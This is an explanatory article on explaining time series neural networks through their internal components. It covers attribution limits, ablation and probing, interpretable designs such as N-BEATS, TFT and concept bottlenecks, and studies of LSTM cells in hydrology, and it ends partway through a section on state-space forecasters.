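# Explaining time series networks by their internal components

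## Time series networks and three levels of explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as hourly electricity demand, a heart trace or a shop's daily sales. Neural networks now forecast and classify time series, often more accurately than older statistical models, but how they turn input into output is hard to follow. Component-level explanation is the attempt to find which internal parts of a trained network a prediction depends on. These components may be layers, attention heads, feed-forward blocks, memory cells, filters or learned features. Component-level explanation lies between the better-known approaches of pointwise attribution, which scores the time steps of the input, and mechanistic analysis, which reconstructs the network's computation.

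### Forecasting and classification

A forecasting network receives the past values of a series and predicts the next ones. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in a general form, in which the network estimates a joint probability distribution for the next H values given the previous C values. Many networks produce only a point forecast, which is a single number for each future step. The input may also hold several variables, or channels. *KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software toolkit for time series models, gives the simple example of predicting the temperature six hours from now from hourly temperature and wind speed over the last three hours.

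A time series classifier assigns one label to a whole series. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of nine speakers pronouncing Japanese vowels. Each recording is a series of 25 frames with 12 channels, and the network gives a probability for each speaker. An explanation of this classifier has to account for one probability, while an explanation of a forecaster has to account for a curve or a distribution over curves, so experiments on forecasters usually track the forecast error instead.

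Three error measures recur, and lower is better for all of them. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so a 10% rise in MSE means the typical error grew by only about 5%. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of repeating the last season, measured on past data. This puts series with different units on one scale. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Ansari and colleagues report a measure closely related to CRPS, the weighted quantile loss, which evaluates the predicted distribution at nine quantiles.

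### How a transformer processes a series

Most of the networks researchers have analyzed in this way are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer works on tokens, which in language are words or pieces of words. A time series has no such built-in units, so the designer has to decide what a token is.

A token can be a single time point, as in Chronos, a forecaster from Amazon. Chronos divides each value by the mean absolute value of the input series, assigns the result to one of just over 4,000 bins between −15 and +15, and passes the bin numbers to T5, a standard language-model architecture. The model then samples the forecast one token at a time, and repeated sampling gives a distribution of possible forecasts. Chronos is also a time series foundation model (TSFM), a forecaster pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training.

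A token can also be a patch, a run of consecutive time points. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, which treats every variable as a separate series and cuts it into patches of 16 points that start 8 points apart. With some padding at the end, an input of 336 points becomes 42 tokens. iTransformer (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses larger tokens, each holding the entire history of one variable. On the Electricity benchmark, which has 321 series, it therefore has 321 tokens however long the history is.

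An embedding step turns each token into a vector of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares each query with all the keys, and uses the matches as weights for mixing the values:

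Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. The feed-forward network (FFN, sometimes called the MLP) comes after attention and transforms each token separately, using the same parameters for all tokens.

The choice of token determines what attention mixes. In PatchTST, an attention head mixes stretches of time within one series, while in iTransformer it mixes variables, and the FFN processes each variable's history separately. A finding that attention matters little in PatchTST therefore implies nothing by itself about attention in iTransformer.

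Neither attention nor the FFN replaces the vectors it works on. Each adds its output to them, and this running sum is the residual stream. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, found the same update rule in all five of the foundation models they studied, Chronos among them. If H(l) stands for the stream after layer l, then

H(l) = H(l−1) + attention(l) + FFN(l)

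where attention(l) depends on H(l−1), and FFN(l) depends on the stream with attention's output already in it. Models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as Chronos, have a further term in the decoder, cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder. A final step converts H(L), the stream after the last layer, into the forecast.

Written out over all layers, the rule makes H(L) the sum of the embedding, one term for every attention block and one for every FFN. The network can be explained component by component because each component has its own term, which an experimenter can read, delete or exchange. Later terms depend on earlier ones, though, so deleting a term changes the input, and therefore the term, of every later component. PatchTST complicates this further by normalising the stream after each addition, which rescales what earlier components added.

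Recurrent and convolutional networks are two older families. A recurrent network goes through the series one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The most common version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also keeps a cell state. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives this state as cₜ = Gⁱ × c′ₜ + Gᶠ × cₜ₋₁. The input gate Gⁱ sets how much of the new candidate value c′ₜ enters the cell, and the forget gate Gᶠ sets how much of the old content stays, so a cell can hold a value over many steps. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series, and each filter responds where the series matches its pattern. In a variant called the temporal convolutional network, no output depends on later inputs, and filters skip over steps to cover a longer history. The natural components are memory cells in LSTMs and filters in convolutional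 networks.

### Scoring the time steps

In practice, most explanations cover only the input. Theunissen and colleagues compared nine other open-source toolkits for time series modelling and found none that focuses mainly on interpretability. Some include models designed to be readable, and some offer limited attribution scores. KnowIt's interpretability techniques are so far all attribution methods.

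Integrated gradients is a typical one. The user picks a baseline input b, often all zeros or the average series, and moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x. Along the way the method records how sensitive the output f is to each time step t. The score of the time step is its average sensitivity times the distance it moved:

scoreₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₜ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. If the network forecasts 30 megawatts for the baseline and 50 for the actual input, the scores divide the 20-megawatt difference among the hours of the input. SHAP, the other widely used method, also has this property.

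The division depends on the baseline and on the method. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve attribution methods using a convolutional classifier and six datasets, and no method was best on every criterion. One test starts from a blank input and adds time points in order of their scores until the classifier again makes 90% of its original predictions. On the FaceDetection dataset, guided backpropagation needed 2% of the points and integrated gradients needed 63%. This is an extreme case because the classifier performed poorly on that dataset, but a user who had run only one of the two methods would not have seen the difference.

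A better method would still face a more basic limit, because two networks can give the same time steps the same weight and compute different things from them. For example, a toy forecaster might have two inputs, demand at this hour yesterday (x₁) and at this hour last week (x₂), both scaled so that 1 is a normal day. Network A outputs their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and network B outputs their product, x₁x₂. When both inputs are 1, both networks forecast 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input a score of ½ in both networks. If yesterday's demand then doubles and last week's falls to zero, A forecasts 1 and B forecasts 0.

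Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. For such methods, and for networks of ordinary expressive power, there are uncountably many pairs of models with identical scores but arbitrarily different responses to a change in the input. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the value raises the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect it. This is a worst-case result over all models a network could represent, so it does not establish how often the problem occurs in trained forecasters. For many questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing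 the input and running the model again, which would immediately distinguish A from B.

Rerunning the model still would not show which part of B does the multiplying. Two networks can even produce the same output for every possible input but compute it differently. Kalnāre and colleagues write that attribution methods "stop at the model boundary".

### One forecast at three levels

Suppose a patch-based transformer takes the last two weeks (336 hours) of a city's electricity demand and forecasts a sharp peak at 18:00 tomorrow. An engineer wants to know why. The answers that follow are invented, but each has the form of an explanation at its level.

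Pointwise attribution returns a score for each of the 336 hours. The highest scores are for the last three evenings and the same weekday last week. If one of those evenings contained a meter fault, the engineer has a reason to distrust the forecast. The scores do not show whether the network copied last week's peak, averaged several peaks or extended a rising trend.

A component-level explanation can come from ablation, which means switching off part of the network and measuring the change. The peak flattens without one particular attention head in layer 2, the error grows at all hours without the FFN in layer 1, and the forecast hardly changes without layer 3. The engineer learns where the peak comes from and which layer might be dispensable, but not what the head computes. The head might carry the shape of last week's peak or only mark the day of the week, and removing it would flatten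 the peak in the same way in either case.

Mechanistic analysis describes how the network's components compute the forecast. The head gives most of its weight to the patch one week before the hours to be forecast and copies a description of it into the stream. The next FFN scales the copied shape by the ratio of this week's general level to last week's, and the output layer converts the result into megawatts. Researchers can use this kind of account to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. For example, shifting last week's peak by two hours should shift tomorrow's forecast peak by two hours. If it does not, the account is wrong. Even a correct account leaves open whether it holds on public holidays or in another city, and how much of the forecast comes from components it does not mention.

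The boundaries between the levels are gradual. Finding that the head in layer 2 puts its weight on last week already reveals part of the mechanism, though far from all of it. At the other end, Kalnāre and colleagues intervene on whole layers, then on single heads, and finally on one head at one time step, where their results are again scores for time steps.

Many researchers also call component-level work "mechanistic", which blurs the boundaries further. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They add that most current research covers only fragments of that goal, and that some techniques now called mechanistic are older than the term. Bao and colleagues present ablations and measurements on the residual stream as tools for mechanistic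 interpretability, and Kalnāre and colleagues use the term in their title. Both groups recover parts of a mechanism, but most of their results concern which layers and heads matter. Under the stricter definition, those results are component-level explanations.

### Decodable, relied on, sufficient

A claim that a component "matters" can rest on different kinds of evidence. It may mean that some property of the series can be decoded from the component's output, that the trained network relies on the component, or that the component can produce the behaviour without the others.

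The usual tool for decoding is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, records a token's activation vector h at some point inside it, and trains a linear model, Wh + b, to predict a property such as whether the patch rises or falls. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, did this for PatchTST on eight datasets. The probe predicted the patch's direction with 94.9 to 99.9% accuracy at the embedding, before any attention or FFN. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful one can compute the property itself. When Kim and Kim tried a small nonlinear probe, it already reached its ceiling at the embedding, so it could not show what the later components add.

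Decoding observes activations without changing them, so a probe might recover the day of the week from layer 3 of the demand forecaster even if no later layer uses it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, distinguishes observing activations, which shows what a model represents, from changing them, which shows what it uses.

A network relies on a component if removing the component makes its output worse. Kim and Kim removed attention from trained PatchTST models, and the average MSE rose by 14.4%. They then trained PatchTST from the start without attention, and its MSE was only 2.0% above that of the full model. So the trained network relied on attention for a task that can be done almost as well without it. Reliance therefore depends on the particular set of trained weights. Removal also can't distinguish an idle component from one that has a duplicate elsewhere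 in the network, since removing either may do no harm.

Conversely, a component is sufficient if it can produce or restore the behaviour without the others. One test is to train the network without the others. PatchTST trained without attention keeps nearly its full accuracy, which shows that the FFN suffices for that accuracy, given an output layer that combines the tokens. Another test is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the behaviour transfers. Neither test shows that the component is necessary. Kim and Kim did not train PatchTST without its FFN, so attention might also suffice.

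## Networks designed so that their components can be read

A designer can also decide in advance what some components are for, then build or train the network to match. Nobody then has to search for the component that handles the daily cycle, for example, because the designer chose where to put it. Whether that component handles only the daily cycle depends on how the design ties it to its assigned role.

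### N-BEATS and the forecast as a sum

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a forecaster from blocks of ordinary fully connected layers, without attention or recurrence. Each block receives a stretch of past values and produces two outputs. One is a partial forecast of the next H values. The other is a reconstruction of the block's own input, which they call the backcast. The next block receives only what the backcast left unexplained:

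input(l+1) = input(l) − backcast(l)

forecast = forecast(1) + forecast(2) + … + forecast(L)

A user can plot every term here because each is already in the units of the series, unlike the terms of a transformer's residual stream.

Inside a block, four layers compute a short list of coefficients, and the block uses them to mix a set of curves called a basis. In the generic version the network learns the curves as well, and Oreshkin and colleagues saw no structure in them. The interpretable version fixes the curves. One stack of three blocks can output only polynomials of low degree p, such as 2 or 3, and a second stack of three blocks can output only waves:

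trend(t) = θ₀ + θ₁t + … + θₚtᵖ

season(t) = Σᵢ [aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit)], with i from 0 to H/2 − 1 for even H

Here t runs from 0 to (H − 1)/H over the forecast. The first stack is called "trend" because a polynomial of low degree can only bend slowly.

Suppose a small network of this kind receives the last four hours, 7, 7, 7, 9, and forecasts the next four, at t = 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. Ideally, the trend stack's backcast is 6, 7, 8, 9 and its forecast is 10, 11, 12, 13. Subtracting the backcast from the input leaves 1, 0, −1, 0 for the seasonality stack, which forecasts another cycle of the same shape, cos(2πt), or 1, 0, −1, 0. The two forecasts add up to 11, 11, 11, 13. The first three hours are flat because the rising trend and the falling cycle cancel, which the total forecast alone would not show.

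Adding 5 to the trend forecast and subtracting 5 from the seasonal one changes the trend to 15, 16, 17 and the season to −4, −5, −6, but the sum is still 11, 11, 11. The network can produce either version because the polynomial includes a constant term, θ₀, and the waves include cos(0) = 1. Training compares only the sum with the outcome, so both splits have the same forecast error. An engineer who took the underlying level of demand from the trend stack might get 10 or 15, depending on which split the network had learned.

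The engineer can resolve the ambiguity in the constant by moving the average of the seasonal part into the trend, which makes both versions the same. But the bases share more than constants. With p = 2, the trend stack can output 16t² − 12t, which is 0, −2, −2, 0 over the four hours, and the seasonality stack can output the same values as −1 + cos(2πt) − sin(2πt). For any even H, the waves span all but one of the H dimensions of the forecast, so the seasonality stack could produce nearly any forecast on its own. The order of the stacks encourages a sensible split, since the trend stack removes slow movement from the input before the seasonality stack receives it, but nothing enforces this split.

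The fixed curves reduce accuracy only slightly. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, the generic version had a symmetric percentage error of 11.168 and the interpretable version 11.174. The interpretable version was slightly better on the older M3 competition (12.43 against 12.47) and somewhat worse on tourism data (a percentage error of 18.97 against 18.47). All of these scores come from ensembles that take the median forecast of 180 networks. The median of sums is not generally the sum of the medians, so the split is exact for each network but not for the ensemble.

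*Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends the design with a part for outside variables and applies it to electricity prices, where it improved on N-BEATS by nearly 20%. The new part can overlap with the seasonal part. Expected load has its own daily cycle, so an evening price peak could appear in either part.

In all these versions, the layers that compute the coefficients are as hard to interpret as those in any other network. N-BEATS shows how much each stack contributes to the forecast, but not why the trend stack produced a slope of 1 rather than 2.

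### Weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

A different approach is to have the network compute weights that a user can inspect. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, designed the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) for problems with many kinds of input, such as a shop's past sales, its location and the dates of coming holidays. At every time step a small network gives each variable a selection weight. For variables x₁ to xₘ,

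v = softmax(g(x₁, …, xₘ, c))

z = v₁g₁(x₁) + … + vₘgₘ(xₘ)

where c summarises the inputs that never change, such as the location, and g and each gⱼ are small networks with gates. The combined vector z goes on to an LSTM and then to a single attention layer. Inputs from the past, inputs known for the future and static inputs each have their own set of weights, and each set sums to one.

Lim and colleagues collected the weights over whole test sets. In a dataset of grocery sales, past sales had the largest median weight among the past inputs, 0.324. In a dataset of hourly electricity use, the hour of the day had the largest, 0.462, followed by past electricity use at 0.359.

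They also changed the attention layer. In ordinary attention each head multiplies its weights by its own value vectors, so a weight of 0.5 in one head and 0.5 in another refer to different things, and their average has no clear meaning. TFT uses the same value matrix W_V for all n heads:

output = [(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n] V W_V W_H

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the attention weights of the separate heads. The bracket is their average, and each row contains one time step's weights on the steps up to it. For electricity and road traffic, the weights peaked at daily intervals, while for stock market volatility they were spread evenly on average. Lim and colleagues also measured how far the weights on each date departed from their average pattern. For the S&P 500, large departures coincided with periods of high volatility, such as the 2008 financial crisis. This use of the weights is fairly safe because it only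 requires that a change in the weights reflects a change in how the network processes its input.

Treating a large weight as a large effect is much less safe. The electricity, traffic and volatility datasets each have one static input, and its weight is 1.000 in all three because a softmax over one item always gives one. The weight would be the same even if the forecast did not depend on that input.

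With several variables, the problem is less obvious. The weight multiplies gⱼ(xⱼ), so a variable's effect also depends on how much gⱼ(xⱼ) changes when the variable does. If the processed values were single numbers instead of vectors, a variable with a weight of 0.9 whose processed value changes by 0.1 would shift the sum by 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 whose processed value changes by 10 would shift it by 1. A variable can also change the other variables' weights, because g receives all the variables. For example, a holiday flag with a weight of 0.01 could still shift weight from past sales to promotions.

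In the grocery data, day of the week had a median weight of only 0.007 among the past inputs, yet the attention weights showed a weekly pattern. The network may well get the weekly cycle from past sales, in which case the calendar input may add little. If so, the low weight applies only to that input, and a user would be wrong to conclude from it that weekdays don't matter for grocery sales.

Apart from the wider debate on what attention explains, the attention weights here don't correspond to single hours. They apply to the output of the LSTM, which has already mixed each hour with earlier ones, so a high weight on 18:00 yesterday is a weight on a summary that ends at 18:00. Gated connections also let information bypass the attention layer.

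Lim and colleagues tested whether the components improve the forecasts. They replaced the selection weights, which the network computes from each input, with trainable weights that are the same for every input. After retraining, the error of the network's 90th-percentile forecasts rose by more than 4% on average. Replacing the attention weights in the same way, or the LSTM with a simple encoding of position, raised it by more than 6% on average, but on the electricity data the median forecast improved without the LSTM. These experiments support the architecture, but they do not test whether the variable with the largest weight in a given forecast is the one that most influenced it.

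Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026) came closer to testing that in *PatchDecomp*. They combined TFT's selection and attention weights into one importance score per input value, replaced the top 5 to 15% of the values with averages, and measured how much the forecast changed. They did the same with their own model, PatchDecomp, which computes its forecast by adding up one contribution from each patch. In all five electricity markets they studied, replacing the top patches changed PatchDecomp's forecast more than replacing the top inputs changed TFT's.

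That comparison involves two different models, and TFT may just react less to missing inputs. Tomioka and Yoshimura removed random patches only from PatchDecomp, so we cannot tell from the test whether TFT's weights identify the inputs TFT relies on better than chance. It is harder to dismiss what they found when they trained each model five times from different random starts: PatchDecomp emphasised roughly the same patches every time, while TFT's importances varied considerably in some markets. Yet TFT had the lowest error in three of the five markets, so an accurate network can evidently distribute its weights in several ways, much as N-BEATS can divide its forecast in several ways. Nixtla, which publishes forecasting software, nevertheless presents TFT's selection weights as "feature importances" in its documentation.

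### Additive contributions that depend on one another

PatchDecomp avoids TFT's gap between weight and effect in one respect, since each contribution is already an amount of the forecast. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, go down to single measurements. Their model, GATSM, has the following form for one attention head:

prediction at time t = Σᵤ Σⱼ a(t, u) × fⱼ(x(u, j))

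The function fⱼ is a learned curve for variable j, the same at every time step, and a(t, u) is the attention weight on step u. A user can plot both, and their product is the contribution of one measurement.

The contributions add up exactly, but they aren't independent, because a(t, u) depends on the whole past. Suppose two time steps have curve values 2 and 4 and weights of ½ each, so they contribute 1 and 2. If a change in the first measurement moves the weights to ¾ and ¼, the second contribution falls from 2 to 1 although the second measurement hasn't changed. PatchDecomp's contributions also depend on one another, since its attention weights come from comparing all patches. So in both models, as with attribution scores, a contribution does not show how the network's output would change if that input changed.

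GATSM had the best average rank of 16 models across eight datasets, ahead of a standard transformer. But the transformer was more accurate on the four datasets where Kim and colleagues found important temporal patterns. For example, it classified astronomical objects into about 14 classes with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for GATSM.

 Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between variables that an additive model cannot represent.

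### Training components to resemble concepts

A concept bottleneck changes the training objective and leaves the architecture mostly alone, whereas the designs above restrict what a component can compute. In the original version, from image recognition, a network first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and then computes its answer from those concepts only. *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2026) adapts the idea to Autoformer, a forecasting transformer, and loosens it by requiring a component only to resemble its concept, not to equal it.

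Their Autoformer has three encoder layers, and the middle one is the bottleneck. They divide either its attention into three heads or its FFN output into three slices. One head or slice has to resemble the output of an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. Another, the clock slice, has to resemble the hour of the day. The third, the free slice, has no assigned concept and can hold any other information useful for the forecast.

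In an ordinary layer the residual stream would carry information past the slices, and the network could ignore them. van Sprang and colleagues therefore remove the residual connection around the bottleneck, so that its output replaces the stream at that point. The training loss then combines forecast error with similarity:

loss = (1 − α) × MSE + α × (1 − average similarity)

They set α to 0.3 in most experiments and measure similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X holds a slice's activations and Y the concept, both with their averages subtracted,

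CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling the activations does not change it.

On electricity data, the FFN bottleneck reached a similarity of 0.80 with the autoregressive model and 0.99 with the hour of the day. In an Autoformer without a bottleneck, no component scored above 0.39 on either. On artificial data made by summing three waves, the heads for two of the waves reached 0.93 and 0.97, but the head for the other wave reached only 0.37. More than half of that wave's variance was noise.

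Similarity alone does not show that the forecast uses the clock slice as a clock, so van Sprang and colleagues intervened on it. They shifted the time stamps of the electricity data by up to 23 hours and left the measurements as they were, which makes the network's knowledge of daily patterns misleading. They ran the network on both the shifted and the correct time stamps. Then they repeated the shifted run with the clock slice's activations from the correct run, a case of activation patching. The other two slices kept their activations from the shifted run:

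FFN output = [shifted slice 1, correct clock slice, shifted slice 3]

With the FFN bottleneck, the error returned almost to its level on unshifted data for every shift. The paper plots these errors without giving their values, but the same kind of model had an average MSE of 0.207 on the unshifted data. The repair required the correct time stamps, but no retraining and no search for the right component.

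The bottleneck's location mattered. In an earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (2024), replacing the clock head in an attention bottleneck worsened the forecasts when the shift was small. Van Sprang and colleagues suspected that attention heads represent time in a more complex way.

The cost in accuracy also depends on the location. The appendix of *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* gives the following MSEs for bottlenecks without a free slice:

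| Dataset | No bottleneck | FFN bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.585 | 3.721 | 3.966 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rate | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.082 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.165 | 0.174 | 0.178 | 0.034 |

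The FFN bottleneck raised the error by 1 to 6%, and each of the six increases was smaller than the standard deviation across five training runs. The attention bottleneck raised it by 3 to 37%. The paper lists a much better traffic result, an MSE of 0.393, for bottlenecks with a free slice, but this is probably a copying mistake, because the same number and standard deviation appear in the neighbouring column for a different error measure.

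On five of the six datasets, the autoregressive model that served as a concept had a lower MSE (last column) than any of the transformers. A user who wants a readable forecaster for those datasets might do better to use the autoregressive model directly.

### What else a labelled component can carry

On the electricity data, by contrast, the transformer with only an autoregressive slice and a clock slice had a lower MSE (0.206) than the autoregressive model (0.497). Access to the hour may account for much of the improvement, and so may the decoder, which the bottleneck does not cover. But the slices may also carry information not covered by their labels, a known problem of concept bottlenecks called leakage. When a network learns its concepts and its main task together, it can encode other information in small variations of a concept's numerical value.

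A CKA score of 0.99 allows more leakage than it appears to. If a slice holds the hour of the day and an unrelated signal with a seventh of the hour's variance, such as yesterday's peak demand, the score is 1/√(1 + (1/7)²), or about 0.99. Labels can also fail because a concept appears outside its slice. In the electricity model, the free slice had a similarity of 0.45 with the hour of the day.

The time-stamp test could not have detected information about yesterday's peak in the clock slice. Both runs used the same measurements, so if the slice encoded anything about demand, the replacement would have carried it too. The test supports the claim that the clock slice carries the information about time that the forecast relies on, but not the stronger claim that the slice carries nothing else.

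Leakage also affects how to judge the small loss of accuracy. De Santis, Tong and colleagues write in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that concept bottleneck models often perform well below ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage, because concepts chosen in advance may not hold enough information for the task. If a bottleneck barely reduces accuracy, the concepts may therefore be well chosen, or the slices may carry information beyond the concepts. To tell these apart, one could swap the clock slice between two days with the same hours but different demand. If the slice holds only the hour, the forecast should not change.

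## Memory cells and filters in recurrent and convolutional networks

In an ordinary LSTM or convolutional network, the memory cells or filters have no assigned roles, so researchers have to work out after training what each one does. Hydrologists have done much of this work on LSTMs, because they can compare the cells with a river basin's stores of water, such as snow and soil moisture.

### A cell that follows the snow

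At each time step, an LSTM cell's new state is the forget gate times its old state plus the input gate times a candidate value, with both gates between 0 and 1. With daily time steps, a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 and input gate near 0 still holds 37% of its content after 100 days. If the forget gate is 0.5 instead, the cell holds less than 1% after a week. A snowpack follows a similar rule, since today's snow is what remains of yesterday's plus any new snowfall. A cell could imitate this by opening the input gate on cold, wet days and lowering the forget gate during a thaw.

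Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, looked for such cells in two US river basins, one where 56% of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing and one where none did. For each basin, they trained an LSTM with only 10 cells to predict a day's river flow from 365 days of weather. The basin records had no measurements of snow or soil water, so they compared the cells with the amounts simulated by an established hydrological model.

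In the snowy basin, several cells correlated strongly with the model's snow, cell 4 most of all. Kratzert and colleagues applied integrated gradients to cell 4 instead of to the forecast. Precipitation had large positive scores and solar radiation had negative ones, but only at temperatures around or below freezing. In the winter they examined, the cell's value began to increase in October and fell as temperatures rose, much as a snowpack would.

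They also measured how far back the weather affected the forecast. During the spring melt it was 140 to 150 days, roughly back to the start of winter, compared with less than 10 to 20 days in summer. This suggests that the forecast uses the winter's precipitation, but it doesn't show whether it does so through cell 4. A long memory is also not specific to snow, because weather from up to about 120 days earlier affected the forecast in the snow-free basin.

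The correlations are weak evidence of how much a water store, such as snow or groundwater, matters for the forecast. Snow returns every year, so any cell with an annual cycle will correlate with it to some extent. Kratzert and colleagues did not remove cell 4 to test whether the forecast relies on it. They also found, but could not explain, that cells correlated more strongly with groundwater in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the river.

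### Reading soil moisture from all the cells

An LSTM can store a quantity such as soil moisture across several cells, for example as the difference between two of them. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) therefore applied a linear probe to all the cells together. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict river flow in 669 British catchments (areas that drain into a given point on a river). The inputs were precipitation, temperature, potential evaporation and 21 fixed properties of the catchment, such as soil texture. The network never received soil moisture or snow depth as an input or a training target.

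With the network frozen, they fitted

soil moisture(i, t) ≈ w · c(i, t) + b

where c(i, t) holds the 64 cell states for catchment i on day t. The weights w and the constant b are the same for all catchments, so the probe cannot adapt to each place. A penalty pushes uninformative weights to zero. The soil moisture values came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that uses a physical model driven by historical weather.

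Two control experiments broke the link between cells and soil. One paired each catchment's cell states with another catchment's soil moisture, and the other shifted the states by 180 days. The table gives the correlations, with the controls compared against their own, slightly different baseline:

| Soil depth | Main result (median) | Control baseline | Other catchment | Shifted 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
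| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The cells of the wrong catchment still give correlations of about 0.7, probably because wet and dry spells tend to cover much of Britain at once. Only the amount by which the right catchment's correlations exceed this is specific to the catchment. The time shift tests whether a seasonal cycle alone could explain the results. Shifting by half a year inverts a regular annual cycle, but a newly fitted probe can undo this by reversing its weights. The correlations in the last column are therefore a rough estimate of what a seasonal cycle alone would give, and the correlations without the shift are well above them.

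Neither control shows how much training contributed. Even an LSTM with random weights accumulates some information about past weather, on which soil moisture depends heavily. Probing an untrained network would have provided the missing comparison.

Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. The median correlation was 0.84, which corresponds to about 71% of the variance. When they fitted the probe to all 669 catchments, the penalty reduced every weight to zero even though the network was the same, so a probe can fail to find information that is present.

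The soil probe followed changes over time but missed the average level in unusually wet or dry catchments. A small nonlinear probe captured that level much better. The median correlation fell to 0.64 against satellite estimates of soil moisture. But the median correlation between the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land is only 0.50, so part of the disagreement comes from the two datasets differing on how wet the soil was.

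### Testing the water balance

Lees and colleagues concluded that the LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. Soil moisture can be decoded from the LSTM, but this does not establish their conclusion, because the forecast may not use that information or may use it wrongly. Several studies from 2026 test model behaviour directly by changing the weather inputs.

*HydroTuring* (2026) tested a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM on 11 physics tests that need only its predicted runoff. The LSTM passed 5. It correctly predicted more runoff from a wetter catchment. But when storms up to ten times the size of the largest one were added, it turned only 7% of the added rain into runoff, although soil with room for 320 mm cannot absorb 526 mm. It also failed a test in which snow fell as rain. This is a different LSTM from the one Lees and colleagues probed, and the tests used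 artificial inputs for an average catchment. Still, a network could track soil moisture well in ordinary weather and respond wrongly once the soil is full.

The result can depend on which change the experimenter makes. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) tested a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU hardly responded to rain on a single grid cell but responded realistically to rain over the whole region. A second model, designed to conserve water, responded correctly to local rain but gave only about a third of the expected response to regional rain. Real storms cover many grid cells, so the training data had not separated local from regional rain.

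Constraining a network to conserve water does not determine which water store, such as soil moisture or snow, each cell represents. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), the cell states of such a network correlated at up to 0.8 with satellite soil moisture but less strongly with snow, even though snow dominates the watershed.

### State-space forecasters

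State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks. One of them did better overall than an LSTM on 531 US watersheds in *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (2025). Mamba, a widely used version, updates its state h by

h(t+1) = A(t) h(t) + B(t) x(t), with A(t) = exp(Δ(t) Λ)

where the network computes the step size Δ from the input. For a channel with Λ = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and a step of 1 keeps 37%, so Δ does the work of a forget gate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that this makes Mamba easier to inspect than a transformer, because a user can read Δ for every channel and time step. But Δ shows how quickly a channel forgets, not what it holds or whether the forecast uses it.

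*SSM-CGM* (2025), a Mamba forecaster of blood glucose, goes further by writing the output as a weighted sum of past inputs:

z(t) = Σⱼ K(t, j) x(j), with j running over the past

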